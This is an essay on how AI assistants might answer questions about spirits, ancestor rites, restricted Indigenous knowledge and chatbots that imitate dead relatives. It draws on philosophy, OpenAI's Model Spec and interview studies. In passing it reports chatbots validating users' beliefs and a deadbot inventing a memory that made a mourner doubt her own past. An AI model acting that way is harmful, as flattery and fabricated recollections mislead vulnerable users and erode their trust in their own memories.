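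According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kwasi Wiredu (1931—2022)*, Wiredu's project of "conceptual decolonization" aimed to rid African thought of harmful parts of inherited culture and of Western ideas that African philosophers had adopted needlessly. In *Can Philosophy Be Intercultural?*, he denies that using Western canons to evaluate African thought is in itself an error. People from different cultures have learned from one another's philosophy, which they could not have done without some common rules of meaning and logic.

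### Knowing and believing in other languages

Sands (2024) describes Wiredu's method as working out what a community counts as rational, then translating its truth claims to compare them with those of others. Translation can go wrong even with basic words. Hallen and Sodipo (1986), in *Knowledge, Belief, and Witchcraft*, studied the Yoruba verbs *mọ̀* and *gbàgbọ́*, which dictionaries translate as "know" and "believe". They began from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's thesis that two translations can fit everything speakers say and still differ in meaning.

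Philosophers writing in English generally agree that a person knows something only if it is true and the person believes it, as *On the Gettier Problem and Yoruba Epistemology* explains. How the person learned it matters less. An English-speaking child who learns from a teacher that the Earth goes round the Sun is said to know it. On Hallen and Sodipo's account, Yoruba speakers use *mọ̀* for what they have witnessed and understood for themselves, and *gbàgbọ́* for what they accept from others. What the child learned from her teacher would then be *gbàgbọ́*, as would her grandmother's stories about an ancestor. A healer who had watched a herb bring down fevers could say *mọ̀*.

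English speakers tend to say that they know scientific facts and believe religious ones. Yoruba verbs divide the same statements differently, so someone who translates "Do you know that your ancestors help you, or do you only believe it?" may be asking whether the person saw it or heard about it. An answer of *gbàgbọ́* ("believe") would then show the source of the idea but very little about the speaker's confidence, and an assistant that took it as an admission of doubt would misunderstand the user.

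The account has weak points. Kalumba, who does not speak Yoruba, finds it unclear how far the first condition for *mọ̀* extends. People can also draw distinctions that their language has no everyday word for. English has no everyday verb for knowing something firsthand, but English courts still exclude some kinds of hearsay.

### Whether religious belief is a different attitude

Even within one language, "believe" may cover two states of mind. Van Leeuwen (2014), in *Religious Credence is not Factual Belief*, argues that people hold most religious ideas differently from facts. A factual belief guides what a person does in every setting, supports inferences about other things and gives way to evidence. Alabama Public Radio (2014) illustrates the idea with children who pretend that a lump of Play-Doh is a cookie but still know not to bite it. Religious credence, as Van Leeuwen calls it, guides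 behavior mainly in certain settings, such as ceremonies, and resists contrary evidence.

One of Van Leeuwen's examples comes from the Vezo of Madagascar, who were more likely to say that a dead man's mind survived after hearing a story about his tomb than after hearing one about his death in hospital. If Van Leeuwen is right, a woman who asks what to offer her father's spirit may not be making the kind of claim that can be corrected with evidence.

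Van Leeuwen, Weisman and Luhrmann (2021), in *To Believe Is Not to Think*, looked for the distinction in ordinary speech by asking people in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu to complete sentences about religious and everyday matters. People in all five countries routinely used different verbs for the two. So people do mark a difference, but it could lie in the subject matter. Szocik, in *A Failed Reactivation of Enlightenment Criticism of Religion by Van Leeuwen*, argues that content alone separates religious beliefs from factual ones. *Behavioral Circumscription and the Folk Psychology of Belief*, a study of more than 5,000 people in 22 countries, also finds that ordinary speakers will say someone believes a thing even when that person's behaviour doesn't match it.

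Levy's more serious objection, in *Religious beliefs are factual beliefs*, is that beliefs about ordinary facts also come and go with the setting, and that many religious beliefs guide behaviour far outside ceremonies. Van Leeuwen stood by the distinction in *Two Paradigms for Religious Representation*. A review of his later book, *Religion as Make-Believe*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that nobody has established how many believers the distinction describes. Some people have a single picture of the world that includes God's creation, and they reject whatever conflicts with it.

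The Azande fit neither description well. Their trust in the oracle guided every important decision, as a factual belief would, but it persisted through repeated failures. An assistant therefore can't assume that talk of spirits is a kind of make-believe that makes no claim about the world. Some users would find that assumption more insulting than open disagreement.

### When doubt becomes an injustice

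In *Testimonial Injustice*, the philosopher Miranda Fricker (2007) provides a way to separate fair doubt from unfair doubt. She defines testimonial injustice as giving a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* (2020) describes how this can happen before anyone speaks, when people hold back because they expect others not to believe them. A patient who expects a lecture about superstition may leave the healer's tonic out of her question, and the assistant then can't warn her about it.

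The definition requires prejudice, so someone who considers the evidence and doubts that a spirit caused a fever does the speaker no injustice. It probably is unjust to doubt a healer's report that the fever began on Tuesday because she also talks to ancestors. Something similar happened in Guan's river experiment, where an accurate forecaster lost some credibility about natural causes when he credited a river spirit.

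Hermeneutical injustice happens earlier, when a gap in a society's shared concepts leaves some people unable to make sense of their experience or explain it to others. The usual example is sexual harassment before the term existed. A model that lacks the vocabulary of indigenous cosmologies creates a related but slightly different problem. The user and her community have the concept, and only the assistant lacks it, so the assistant can often fix the problem by asking what she means.

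### Three policies for an assistant

These arguments suggest three policies that a developer could adopt. The table shows how each would handle the same requests.

| Request | One scientific standard | The user's own standard | A shared standard for testable claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What should I offer my father's restless spirit?" | Describes the custom and says that there is no good evidence for spirits | Says what will calm him | Describes the custom and gives no verdict on spirits |
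| "The diviner says I'm ill because I quarrelled with my brother and angered an ancestor. Is she right?" | Rejects the ancestor and looks for a medical cause | Accepts the diagnosis | Discusses the illness and the quarrel, and says that no agreed test could settle the ancestor's part |
| "Will my healer's tonic lower my blood pressure?" | Reports the evidence | Relies on the healer's word | Reports the evidence |

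**One scientific standard everywhere** would be consistent. The tonic has the same effect on a body in Lagos as in Stockholm, and people in both cities deserve to know what it does. A tactful version could leave out the disclaimer in the first row. Winch's argument is still a problem, because someone making an offering may not be proposing a hypothesis, in which case judging the offering by its measurable results misses its point. To meet Wiredu's objection, developers would also have to judge Western folk beliefs as strictly as African ones.

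People who share a culture can disagree about its beliefs, so it is hard to say what the user's own standard is, even if applying it everywhere seems the most respectful policy. Bachmann (2021) reports that self-declared witches in Nigeria want the state to recognise them as a religion, while Nigerian humanists such as Leo Igwe call witchcraft belief a superstition and criticise Pentecostal churches for encouraging it. In *Understanding A (Secular) Primitive Society*, Lerner (2006) draws on the anthropologist Mary Douglas to argue that traditional societies also have secular and unorthodox members. An assistant that adopts "the local view" usually sides with whoever has the most authority locally.

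The policy can also be condescending. Suppose a Nigerian and a Swede both ask why their shops failed, and the assistant discusses witchcraft with one and cash flow with the other. It has decided for the Nigerian that she has no use for the better-supported explanation. The policy works better when users state their own standard, but most people have more than one. A woman who takes a healer's tonic alongside her tablets may well want to know whether the tonic works in the same sense as the tablets.

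**A shared standard for testable claims, with restraint on the rest,** applies to individual claims, not whole practices. A claim is testable here if people who disagree about it could agree beforehand on what would count against it. The diviner's diagnosis in the table contains several claims. Whether the brothers quarrelled is a question of fact. Research can examine whether family conflict can harm health, and Horton thought the diviners were partly right about it. It is also possible to test whether offerings cure this disease more often than no treatment, even if nobody has kept count. No agreed test could show whether the ancestor was angry.

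It is hard to say who should decide which claims are testable. Winch complained that Evans-Pritchard had made science the only standard for which ideas were mystical, and a developer who sorts claims into testable and untestable is open to the same charge. Believers can also make a claim untestable after a failure, as the Azande did, by saying that someone had evil thoughts during the rite. And a person who thinks her ancestor is as real as her brother may not like being told that the ancestor's anger can't be tested, since she considers it an ordinary fact.

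This third policy still has the most support in these debates. It relies on the ability to tell what works from what doesn't, which Winch himself found among the Azande, and on the shared standards that Wiredu thought any exchange between cultures requires. It is less neutral than it looks, because it decides by evidence wherever evidence is available. Most people also go by evidence when they choose a bridge or a well, whatever they believe about spirits.

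Restraint is hardest to justify when a user asks outright whether a belief is true. If an assistant tells an American plainly that there is no good evidence the planets affect her love life, it should be just as direct with a Ghanaian who asks whether a curse ruined his.

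## Answering from within a practice without deceiving

Most people who ask about these practices aren't asking whether a belief is true. Suppose a Vietnamese woman dreams that her dead grandmother is asking for food, and she asks an assistant what to put on the family altar. A useful answer might suggest rice, a few dishes her grandmother liked and some incense. A strict critic could call this answer dishonest, because the assistant is helping with the offering despite having no good evidence that her grandmother is there or that the dead can eat.

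### Detached statements

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz discussed a similar case in the 1970s. A man who eats meat goes to dinner with a vegetarian friend, notices meat in one of the dishes and tells her, "You shouldn't eat this." He doesn't think she has any real reason to avoid meat, and she knows that. He is telling her what she should do from a vegetarian's point of view. Raz called this a detached statement. He was mainly interested in law, where a lawyer can tell a client what the law requires without thinking anyone ought to obey it. He also imagined a Catholic expert on rabbinical law advising an observant Jewish friend.

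A detached statement can correct people's beliefs about their own practice as well as report them. The vegetarian may believe that the dish is fine, in which case her friend has corrected her by her own standard. An assistant that answers from within a practice can be right or wrong in the same way, so it has to know the custom even if it gives no verdict on spirits. If it told the woman to clear the food away before the incense had burned down, her aunt could point out the mistake without either of them settling whether the grandmother had come.

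Raz's examples concern what someone should do. "Cook the dishes she liked" fits them easily, but "she's hungry because nobody has made an offering since New Year" sounds like a claim about the grandmother. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker's work on presupposition helps with this kind of sentence. He pointed out that people can treat something as given in a conversation without believing it, as long as they accept it for the purposes of the conversation and recognise that the others are doing the same. A guide in an Egyptian tomb can say, "His spirit came through this door to collect the food", and visitors won't assume that the guide believes it.

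Both accounts depend on what the listener knows. The vegetarian has seen her friend eat meat, and the visitors know that the guide is doing a job. Users have much less information about an assistant. Some treat it as a search engine, while others, as Zheng and colleagues found, see chatbots as trusted moral authorities. It is therefore safer for the assistant to say whose view it is giving, with a phrase such as "in many Vietnamese families". Once is usually enough, because repeating "according to this belief" in every sentence starts to suggest that the belief is false.

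Deception depends on what the listener ends up believing. If the woman comes away thinking that the assistant has grounds for saying that her grandmother is hungry, she has been misled. This is true whatever happens inside the model, even if it has no beliefs to be detached from and so can't make detached statements.

### When the defence fails

The defence stops working when the user sincerely asks for a verdict. If the vegetarian asks her friend whether he thinks eating meat is wrong, he can't say yes and explain later that he was speaking from her point of view. "Was it really my grandmother?" is the same sort of question if the woman means it. People sometimes ask such things as part of a story or a game, and then the shared assumptions still hold. The rest of the conversation usually shows whether the question is sincere, and if it doesn't, the assistant should assume it is.

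It also fails when the user misunderstands the assistant's stance. The woman might reply, "So you can tell she's upset with me?" Everything the assistant has told her so far may be true, but she has mistaken a description of a custom for a finding about her grandmother. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, notes that there are plenty of ways to deceive people using only true facts. The assistant can correct the misunderstanding in one sentence by saying that it was describing how families read such dreams and has no way of knowing what her grandmother feels.

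The remaining failure can happen even when nobody is deceived. Suppose the woman has diabetes and plans to give her own meals to the altar until the dreams stop. She may fully understand the assistant's stance, and its account of the custom may be accurate. The assistant would still be wrong to help with the menu without warning her that skipping meals could endanger her, whether or not she asked about her health.

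An assistant can sometimes step outside a practice without contradicting it. Vietnamese families normally eat the food themselves once the incense has burned down, so the woman can follow the custom without going hungry. Raz's Catholic adviser would find something similar in rabbinical law, which excuses people from a fast that would endanger them. An assistant that knows the Vietnamese custom can give the woman the medical warning and add that her own tradition doesn't require the sacrifice, which may persuade her more than the warning does.

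How much risk is enough is a matter of judgement. A bowl of rice and a stick of incense cost almost nothing, and a mistake about them harms nobody. But stopping a medicine, borrowing a large sum or accusing a neighbour of witchcraft may do harm that can't be undone.

### The steps of an answer

An assistant should first work out whether the user wants it to explain, perform, advise or judge. It should then answer that request, check whether any of the three failures is a reason to step outside the practice, and add a verdict only if the user asked for one or the risk justifies one.

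The first step, working out what the user wants, is often the hardest. A woman who writes "I dreamed that my grandmother asked me for food" hasn't asked a question. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes a Model Spec describing how it wants its models to behave. According to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), under the newest version the model should cover all the likely meanings of an ambiguous request if it can, and seek clarification as needed. A reply to the woman could briefly describe how families respond to such a dream, then ask whether she would like help preparing something or would rather talk about her grandmother. It shouldn't begin by asking whether she believes in spirits, because she can use the reply either way and the question might feel like a test.

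If she wants an explanation, she might ask, "What does it mean when a dead grandmother asks for food?" A good reply would be: "Many Vietnamese families would take it as a sign that she lacks something or feels forgotten. They often cook a few dishes she liked, put them on the altar with incense and invite her to eat. Families differ, so an older relative may know how yours does it." All of this is true whatever happens to people after death. A bad reply would open with how the sleeping brain processes memories, which isn't what she asked. Another bad reply would say that her grandmother is starving and that bad luck will follow, which presents one family's possible reading as fact and adds a threat.

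Asking the assistant to perform part of the practice raises fewer problems than one might expect. Suppose she writes, "Give me the words to say at the altar." The assistant can write the text, which Vietnamese speakers call a *văn khấn*, with spaces for the names, the address and the lunar date. The woman will be the one speaking, so the assistant asserts nothing about spirits, just as a speechwriter doesn't personally make the promises in a speech. It would be wrong for the assistant to supply the grandmother's side of the conversation, such as "She forgives you, but she is cold and wants a new coat." Some families would go to a medium for a message like that, and an assistant that makes one up is claiming a contact it doesn't have.

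Advice takes more care because the woman has something to lose. Her aunt says that the dream calls for a ceremony costing 20 million dong, roughly 750 US dollars, and the woman asks whether to pay. In a good reply, the assistant would say that many families would make do with a meal at home, ask whether the person who recommended the ceremony is also selling it, and suggest that she invite her aunt to cook with her. It doesn't need to take a position on spirits, because the cheaper plan makes sense whether or not the grandmother's spirit is present. It would be a mistake to reply "You should honour your traditions", which leaves the decision to whoever in the family is most insistent, or "Don't waste money on superstition", which ignores what the meal might be worth to a grieving family. If the aunt had promised that the ceremony would cure a sick child, the assistant would have to say that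 there is no good evidence for that.

Finally, she may ask the assistant, "Was it really her?" It should then give its own view, with confidence that matches the evidence. It could say, "I don't think so, though I can't rule it out. Dreams about people we have lost are common, and memory and grief are enough to explain them. I don't know of any good evidence that the dead visit us in dreams. Many people in your tradition would disagree with me, and you can still cook her the meal." Answering only "No, spirits don't exist" would claim more than anyone can show. "Only you can know that" is gentler but evasive, because it suggests that there is no evidence to report.

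Parts of a dream may be easier to judge than the whole. If the grandmother complained that water had got into her grave, someone could go and look. A wet grave wouldn't prove that she had spoken, since rain could also explain it, but the family would probably still want to know.

An assistant should also give the same verdict to everyone who asks. Guan's results suggest that it might give a believer's answer when a question is phrased in a believer's terms. An assistant that tells a sceptical grandson "probably not" and his devout cousin "yes" has misled at least one of them. It can reasonably vary its tone and how much it explains.

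### What OpenAI's rules require

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the newest version on 29 October 2026, reorganised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes honesty and transparency as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. An assistant could describe what families cook without breaking this rule, but would plainly break it by claiming to sense the grandmother's presence.

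The rule on objectivity is harder to apply. Newsroom America reports that the model should approach questions objectively by default. Users and developers can explicitly ask it to take a particular perspective, but it shouldn't infer that they want one merely from what it thinks they would like to hear. The woman who asked about the altar never wrote "answer as a believer". On a strict reading, then, the assistant must not tell her that her grandmother is hungry, even if her wording clearly suggests that she believes it.

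The assistant can still tell her what to cook, because a statement of what a practice prescribes is objective and doesn't require adopting a perspective. Her wording is good evidence about which question she is asking. Under OpenAI's new guidance on context, the model should use such evidence to understand people's intentions, but this doesn't justify giving her whatever answer she seems to be hoping for.

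Because only an explicit request can override the objectivity rule, it appears to work like a user-level default rather than a guideline. In an earlier version, OpenAI (2025) ranked instructions by authority: root rules that nobody can override, then system, developer and user levels, and finally guidelines. User-level defaults give way only to explicit instructions, while context alone can override a guideline. For instance, asking for a realistic pirate is enough to lift the guideline against swearing. Mowshowitz, who compared the two versions, found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged.

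This affects how far an assistant can adapt to a country. For its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT, OpenAI promised that localisation would never override anything above the level of a guideline, except to comply with the law. If objectivity ranks above a guideline, the company couldn't make ChatGPT affirm ancestral visits by default in Vietnamese while doubting them in English. OpenAI encourages other businesses that build on its models to make the same promise but doesn't require them to.

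Other parts of the document limit how far the assistant may go in correcting her. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". An assistant would be doing roughly that if it ignored the altar and talked about unresolved grief. But the same passage asks the model to consider how the user might respond to relevant information or overlooked consequences, and to raise them when appropriate. The woman might well want to know that a meal at home would be enough before she pays 20 million dong.

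According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI also clarified in August 2026 how its models should handle false or unsupported premises. It has separate guidance for users who show signs of delusion. The premise that the grandmother is hungry needs attention if someone plans to cure a child's fever by feeding the grandmother, because the plan depends on it, but not if someone only asks for an explanation of the custom.

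None of these rules mentions anything as specific as an ancestor's request for food, so applying them takes interpretation. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers and so don't help the model learn what to do in difficult cases. OpenAI describes the document as partly a target for future behaviour, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests for how well models follow it. Other developers set their own rules, which may lead to different answers in the same cases.

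### Gurus and gods as chatbots

Some operators make their chatbot's perspective clear by building it into the product. Deepa Bharath's August 2026 Associated Press report, carried by ABC News as *Need spiritual guidance?* (2026), describes several examples. The Indian guru Jaggi Vasudev, known as Sadhguru, has an app whose AI feature answers from a database of his teachings. "Digital Deepak" draws on decades of talks and writings by the self-help author Deepak Chopra. On GitaGPT, a free service run by Vikas Sahu, avatars of the god Krishna give advice based on the Bhagavad Gita, a Hindu scripture.

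People have understandable reasons for turning to chatbots for spiritual guidance. Kripa Vaidyanathan, a yoga instructor in Chennai, told Bharath that her family consulted a high-profile guru after her 27-year-old niece died in a car crash. He told the grieving mother that the death was the work of karma and that she should use it to connect with her inner nature. Vaidyanathan called the remark "cruel and extremely unhelpful". The family turned to ChatGPT, which she found easier because it didn't judge them and was always available.

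The guru's answer seems to have been sincere, and Vaidyanathan didn't dispute the doctrine. She told Bharath that she understands how karma works. A reply can be honest and correct within a practice and still be a terrible thing to say to a mother who has just lost her child. An assistant that knew the doctrine equally well could do the same damage. To avoid it, the assistant has to judge which part of a tradition a person needs to hear, and when.

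A persona changes what counts as deception. Someone who opens an app labelled as an AI companion and reads "I taught this to Arjuna on the battlefield" knows that a program wrote the sentence in Krishna's voice. The user and the operator share that assumption, as the visitors and the guide shared theirs in the tomb. For OpenAI's models, the operator's instruction would also count as an explicit request for a perspective, which the altar question lacked.

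But the persona covers only what the user has agreed to treat as a performance. If she sincerely asks whether she is talking to a god, the assistant should say no, even if that spoils the effect. It should also answer outside the persona when a user asks the Krishna avatar whether he can stop taking his heart medicine. An app playing a spirit medium could tell the woman that grandmothers who ask for food are often asking to be remembered. If she then started pleading with her grandmother through the app, the assistant would have good reason to think she no longer saw it as a performance, and should drop the role.

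GitaGPT uses a language model to compose new sentences, and nothing guarantees that they follow from the Gita, even if the Gita itself is infallible. Sahu told Bharath that he trusts the chatbot because it is based on the word of God, and asked, "How could Krishna steer anyone wrong?" But a devout Hindu arguably has more reason than an atheist to worry about answers that depart from the scripture, since they attribute a program's words to God.

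Liz Bucar, a professor of religion at Northeastern University, makes the related objection in ABC News that a sacred text needs a community to interpret it, and that without such teaching "it's just words on a page". The Gita's history supports her. In 1897 the Indian nationalist Bal Gangadhar Tilak cited it to defend a famous killing, while Gandhi read it as a lesson in non-violence. An avatar that gave only one of these readings in Krishna's voice would hide the disagreement from the user. It could avoid this by staying in character but saying that commentators differ.

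Chatbots modelled on living teachers are easier to check, because users can look up what Chopra has written and Chopra can object to what the program tells people. Their operators may also have something to sell. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, which covers an earlier version of the spec, says developers may define specialised roles but may not make an AI pretend to be neutral while secretly pushing an agenda. That rule allows an openly devotional app but not a supposedly neutral wellness coach that steers people towards one guru's paid courses, whether or not the coach mentions a god.

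### Whether to add a standing disclaimer

A developer could avoid many of these judgements by having the assistant say in every such answer that it is describing a belief no scientific evidence supports. There is a reasonable case for this disclaimer, which would take only a few seconds to read. An assistant can't see the user's face and may never find out that she has mistaken a description of a belief for confirmation of it. It also talks to so many people that even a rare misunderstanding would mislead many of them. And because chatbots often validate what users say, as researchers note in ABC News, a user may take a lack of expressed doubt as further agreement.

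Developers would be unlikely to apply the disclaimer evenly. Few people would want it under a recipe for Easter lamb or an answer about what to wear to a baptism. Including it in answers about ancestor offerings but not communion would be close to the double standard that Wiredu objected to. Applying it to everything would be fair but absurd, because even an answer about when Lent begins would have to say that there is no scientific evidence for the resurrection.

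Repeating the disclaimer in every answer is also patronising. The vegetarian would soon tire of a friend who said at every meal that he personally saw nothing wrong with meat. The Vietnamese woman has probably known since childhood that many people don't share her family's view of the dead, so the disclaimer gives her no new information and implies that she can't tell a custom from a scientific finding. It may also do some harm, because a user who has learned to skip the last line of every answer will skip it even when it contains a warning about a tonic.

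Maginative reports that OpenAI also forbids the model to steer users by selectively leaving out key perspectives, a rule that supporters of a disclaimer could cite because the scientific view of ghosts is surely a perspective. The examples given are climate policy and taxation, where the user wants to know what to think about a disputed question. Leaving out the scientific view would steer the woman if she had asked whether the visit was real, but she asked only what to cook.

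Stray proposes another test, by which an answer on a controversial topic is neutral when as many people as possible on each side say that it fairly includes their perspective, with the same percentage approving on both sides. He considers "objectivity" too incoherent a concept to be useful. A developer could show the altar reply to Vietnamese people who make offerings and to people who think the dead are simply gone. "Many families would take it as a sign that she feels forgotten" would probably satisfy most people in both groups. Adding a disclaimer might raise approval slightly in the second group but lower it much more in the first.

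Stray designed the test for politics, and it shouldn't decide everything here. Believers and sceptics might both approve of a vague answer that helped nobody, and their approval wouldn't make a useless tonic work. For questions of custom, though, the test is a better guide than the instincts of a developer's staff, who may all come from one side.

Warning users when the situation calls for it seems better than showing a permanent warning. The assistant would say whose view it is describing, and add a warning when the user asks for its own judgment, misunderstands its stance or is about to take a serious risk. Apps that speak as gods or gurus have a stronger reason for a permanent notice, because the persona makes users more likely to misunderstand that stance, but the notice can be displayed on the screen instead of repeated in every reply.

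That conclusion would be weaker if many users mistook a plain description for an endorsement, and nobody seems to have measured how many do. Researchers could test this by showing people the altar reply with and without the extra line, then asking whether they think the assistant believes the grandmother was really there.

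## Ancestor rites, restricted knowledge and simulated dead relatives

An assistant can answer from within a practice only if it knows the practice, and ancestor rites vary between households. They depend on the family's religion, region and line of descent, the occasion, and who is there to lead. A user who asks "How do I set the table for my grandfather?" has left out nearly all of this.

### A Korean holiday table

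Korean families who keep Confucian ancestor rites observe two main kinds. *Charye* takes place on holidays such as Lunar New Year and Chuseok, the autumn harvest festival. *Jesa* marks the anniversary of a death. By custom, the eldest son leads both.

Suppose a man asks, just before Lunar New Year, about his grandfather's ritual table. A generic answer drawn from recipe pages and travel guides might tell him to start around midnight, set out soup and *jeon* (fried pancakes), put red fruit to the east and white fruit to the west, and read a formal prayer. Most of this advice would be wrong or open to dispute, even though it would sound expert.

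Sungkyunkwan, a national Confucian organisation, places jesa, a Korean ancestral rite, between 11 pm and 1 am but accepts early evening if the family agrees, according to Asia Business Daily's *If It Was Food the Deceased Liked, It's Okay*. For the New Year rite, *Family Rituals*, a manual by the Chinese philosopher Zhu Xi that guided Korean practice under the Joseon kingdom (1392–1910), prescribes a glass of liquor, a cup of tea and a dish of fruit, as Kwon (2021) reports. In this version, the family offers one drink and recites no prayer.

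Sungkyunkwan says that no ritual text contains the rule about red and white fruit, according to Asia Business Daily's *No Need to Fry Jeon on Chuseok... It's Not Proper*. It also considers jeon unnecessary, citing a collection of Joseon writings that calls oily food improper for ancestral rites. Asia Business Daily's *Charye Tables Differ from Jesa Tables* reports that researchers found no rules in old family archives and diaries about the kinds of food, the number of dishes or their arrangement.

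An assistant that has learned all this could still make the mistake of telling the man that his mother has been doing it wrong for forty years. Even the authorities differ. Sungkyunkwan's model table for Chuseok includes seasoned vegetables, which the archive researchers think families added later. Yoon (1997), in *A Study on the Comparision of Religious Diet in Kang-Neung Area*, interviewed people in one Korean region and found that the food and its arrangement differed from home to home. Sungkyunkwan's chairman says that attitude matters more than the dishes, which each family can adjust. The family has a good reason to fry jeon if the grandfather liked it.

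A better reply would ask whether the table is for the holiday or the anniversary of the death, because that changes the answer most. It could then say that fruit, rice cakes and a drink are enough by the old standards, that many families add more, and that he should follow his own family's habit if he knows it.

### When to send the user to someone else

The man's aunt is probably a better source on the family table than any model, so the assistant should suggest asking her if it can. Referral matters more when a rite needs someone with a particular standing, such as a priest or the head of a lineage, or when the rite can't be repeated. A family that puts out the wrong fruit can correct it next year, but it can't redo a burial, which the Igbo benchmark also covers.

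Advice to ask one's elders doesn't help someone who has none. A Korean adoptee in Minnesota may have turned to an assistant for that reason. The assistant can convert the lunar date of a death to this year's calendar, translate an old family register, draft a message to a distant cousin or look for a temple nearby. It can also describe the simplest recorded version of the rite, Zhu Xi's offering of liquor, tea and fruit, which are cheap, easy to find and produce no smoke. The assistant should say where that version comes from and that the user's own family may have done something else, or she could mistake a reconstruction for her family's practice.

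Some families whose members live far apart have moved the rite online. *(Re)animating the ancestors* (Sparrow and Zhang, 2025) describes a 2016 virtual cemetery from Hong Kong that mourners enter with a headset and gloves.

### Knowledge that a community restricts

Communities may restrict some knowledge of their rites, even among their own members, to initiated people, one sex or certain families. In about 1940, Pitjantjatjara men in central Australia told the anthropologist Charles Mountford in confidence about sacred places and objects. He published much of what they told him in *Nomads of the Australian Desert* in 1976. Members of the Pitjantjatjara Council went to court because women, children and uninitiated men in their communities might see the book, and the Supreme Court of the Northern Territory ordered a halt to sales in the territory.

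The order covered one territory, and copies stayed on library shelves elsewhere. A language model makes the problem harder because it may have been trained on such a book, or on something that quotes it, without any sign that the restricted details were secret. It also can't determine whether the person asking is an initiated man, his daughter or a tourist.

The CARE Principles are the best-known statement of what outsiders owe communities here. A network of Indigenous data organisations drew them up, and Carroll, Garba and colleagues (2020) formally published them in *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance*. In the principles, "data" includes traditional knowledge. The principles don't discuss AI assistants, so the last column of the table extends each one to them.

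| Principle | What it requires | What it could mean for an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Collective benefit | Indigenous peoples gain from the use of their data | A developer that trains on a people's recordings gives them a model that handles their language well |
| Authority to control | They decide how others use it | The developer asks permission for restricted material or leaves it out |
| Responsibility | Those who use the data show how this supports the people concerned | The developer says which collections it used and whom to contact |
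| Ethics | The people's rights and wellbeing come first at every stage | The assistant doesn't repeat secret details merely because they are online |

Researchers already had the FAIR principles, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* presents the two sets as complementary, but they can conflict. FAIR would favour scanning Mountford's book and making it searchable, while CARE would leave that decision to the Pitjantjatjara. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a body of text can be fully open and still violate a community's collective authority. *IKTRACE* (2026) recounts how Te Hiku Media, a Māori tribal radio station, dealt with this by writing its own licence for its language recordings and refusing companies that wanted to buy them.

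Assistants have good reasons to discuss restricted knowledge openly. Scholars can't study or criticise a religion if they may not discuss its contents, and secrecy can protect people who mistreat initiates. Some members may want knowledge that their elders deny them. Refusing also protects little if the user can borrow the book. But the men who confided in Mountford never agreed to have their secrets released worldwide, and an assistant that shared the details would give them to anyone who asked, including the children the men wanted to keep the secrets from.

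A reasonable default is for the assistant to explain that restricted knowledge exists, describe what the community has made public and leave out the rest. The assistant should set this default aside when someone is in danger. A boy whose initiation wound has become infected needs a doctor, and his mother needs medical advice, whatever the rules of secrecy. The assistant also should not treat everything Indigenous as secret, since many communities publish their stories and customs so that people will know them.

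### Who speaks for a community

Authority to control knowledge depends on somebody being able to exercise it. In 1994, a group of Ngarrindjeri women in South Australia opposed a bridge to Hindmarsh Island because of knowledge about the area that only women could hold. They put some of it in sealed envelopes marked to be read only by women. The federal minister, a man, banned the bridge without reading them, and a court overturned his ban partly for that reason.

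Other Ngarrindjeri women then said they had never heard of such knowledge. A royal commission concluded in 1995 that its supporters had invented it. In 2001, after a trial in which supporters gave evidence, a federal judge was not persuaded that they had invented it.

Outsiders could not have settled this by asking "the community", and a developer looking for permission will be tempted to accept it from whichever body grants it. An assistant can at least say whose position it is reporting. "The Pitjantjatjara Council objected" is more accurate than "Aboriginal people believe", and Te Hiku Media's licence doesn't commit every Māori tribe to its terms. If members of a community disagree publicly, the assistant should say so.

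### Chatbots that imitate the dead

Families face the same question of authority when a relative creates a *deadbot*, a chatbot that imitates a particular person who has died. The relative supplies messages, recordings and descriptions, and the operator puts these into a language model's instructions or trains the model further on them. The model then writes what the person might plausibly have answered. Other software can add a cloned voice and a moving face. The records may be enough for the model to imitate how a grandfather talked, but they cover only a small part of his life, and the model will still answer questions about days they don't mention.

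In 2016 the programmer Eugenia Kuyda released one of the first well-known simulations of a dead person. She and her team built it from thousands of a dead friend's text messages. Such simulations have since become easy to make. 中工网's *AI“复活”逝者要有清晰边界* (2026), a Chinese commentary arguing for clear limits, describes a Peking University student, Xue Hanlin, who built an imitation of his father in a little over three hours. Chinese sellers charge from 9.9 yuan (less than two US dollars) for an animated photograph to tens of thousands of yuan for the most elaborate products.

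For *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people in China who had talked to a deadbot for at least a month. Half had recreated a grandparent and seven a parent. Seventeen used Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot, so the issue also concerns companies that make general-purpose assistants.

Most of them said that it brought relief. One woman felt guilty because she had once thought that her suffering grandmother might be better off dead. She said that talking to the imitation felt like being forgiven, though "I know it is not real". Another had confided her grief to a friend, who told her that what's done is done. The chatbot was available at any hour, and nobody had to worry about tiring it.

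Users also changed their simulated relatives over time by leaving out family secrets and correcting replies that sounded wrong. One woman said she was gradually forgetting how stern her father had been because she didn't want him to be like that.

In the most troubling example, a woman showed an old photograph to a program imitating her grandmother. The program replied that it had been windy that day and that the woman had wrapped her scarf round her grandmother's neck. The woman couldn't remember this, and began to wonder whether she had forgotten it or the program had made it up. The reply made her unsure of her own past even though she knew she was talking to software.

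These interviews can't show how common either the comfort or the confusion is. Li and Lan recruited on social media, where people who like new technology are easy to find, and the one-month minimum excluded anyone who tried a deadbot once and disliked it. They had no comparison group of mourners who didn't use a deadbot, and they say the long-term clinical effects remain unclear.

### Deadbots in Chinese ancestor rites

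Speaking to the dead is an old part of Chinese mourning. *A prolonged journey* explains that relatives tell a memorial portrait the family news and ask it for blessings. Some users therefore see little new in deadbots. One person quoted in *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) pointed out that people have always talked at graves and imagined the replies. Another warned that a chatbot could overwrite real memories. Unlike a deadbot user, a mourner at a grave makes up the replies and knows where they came from.

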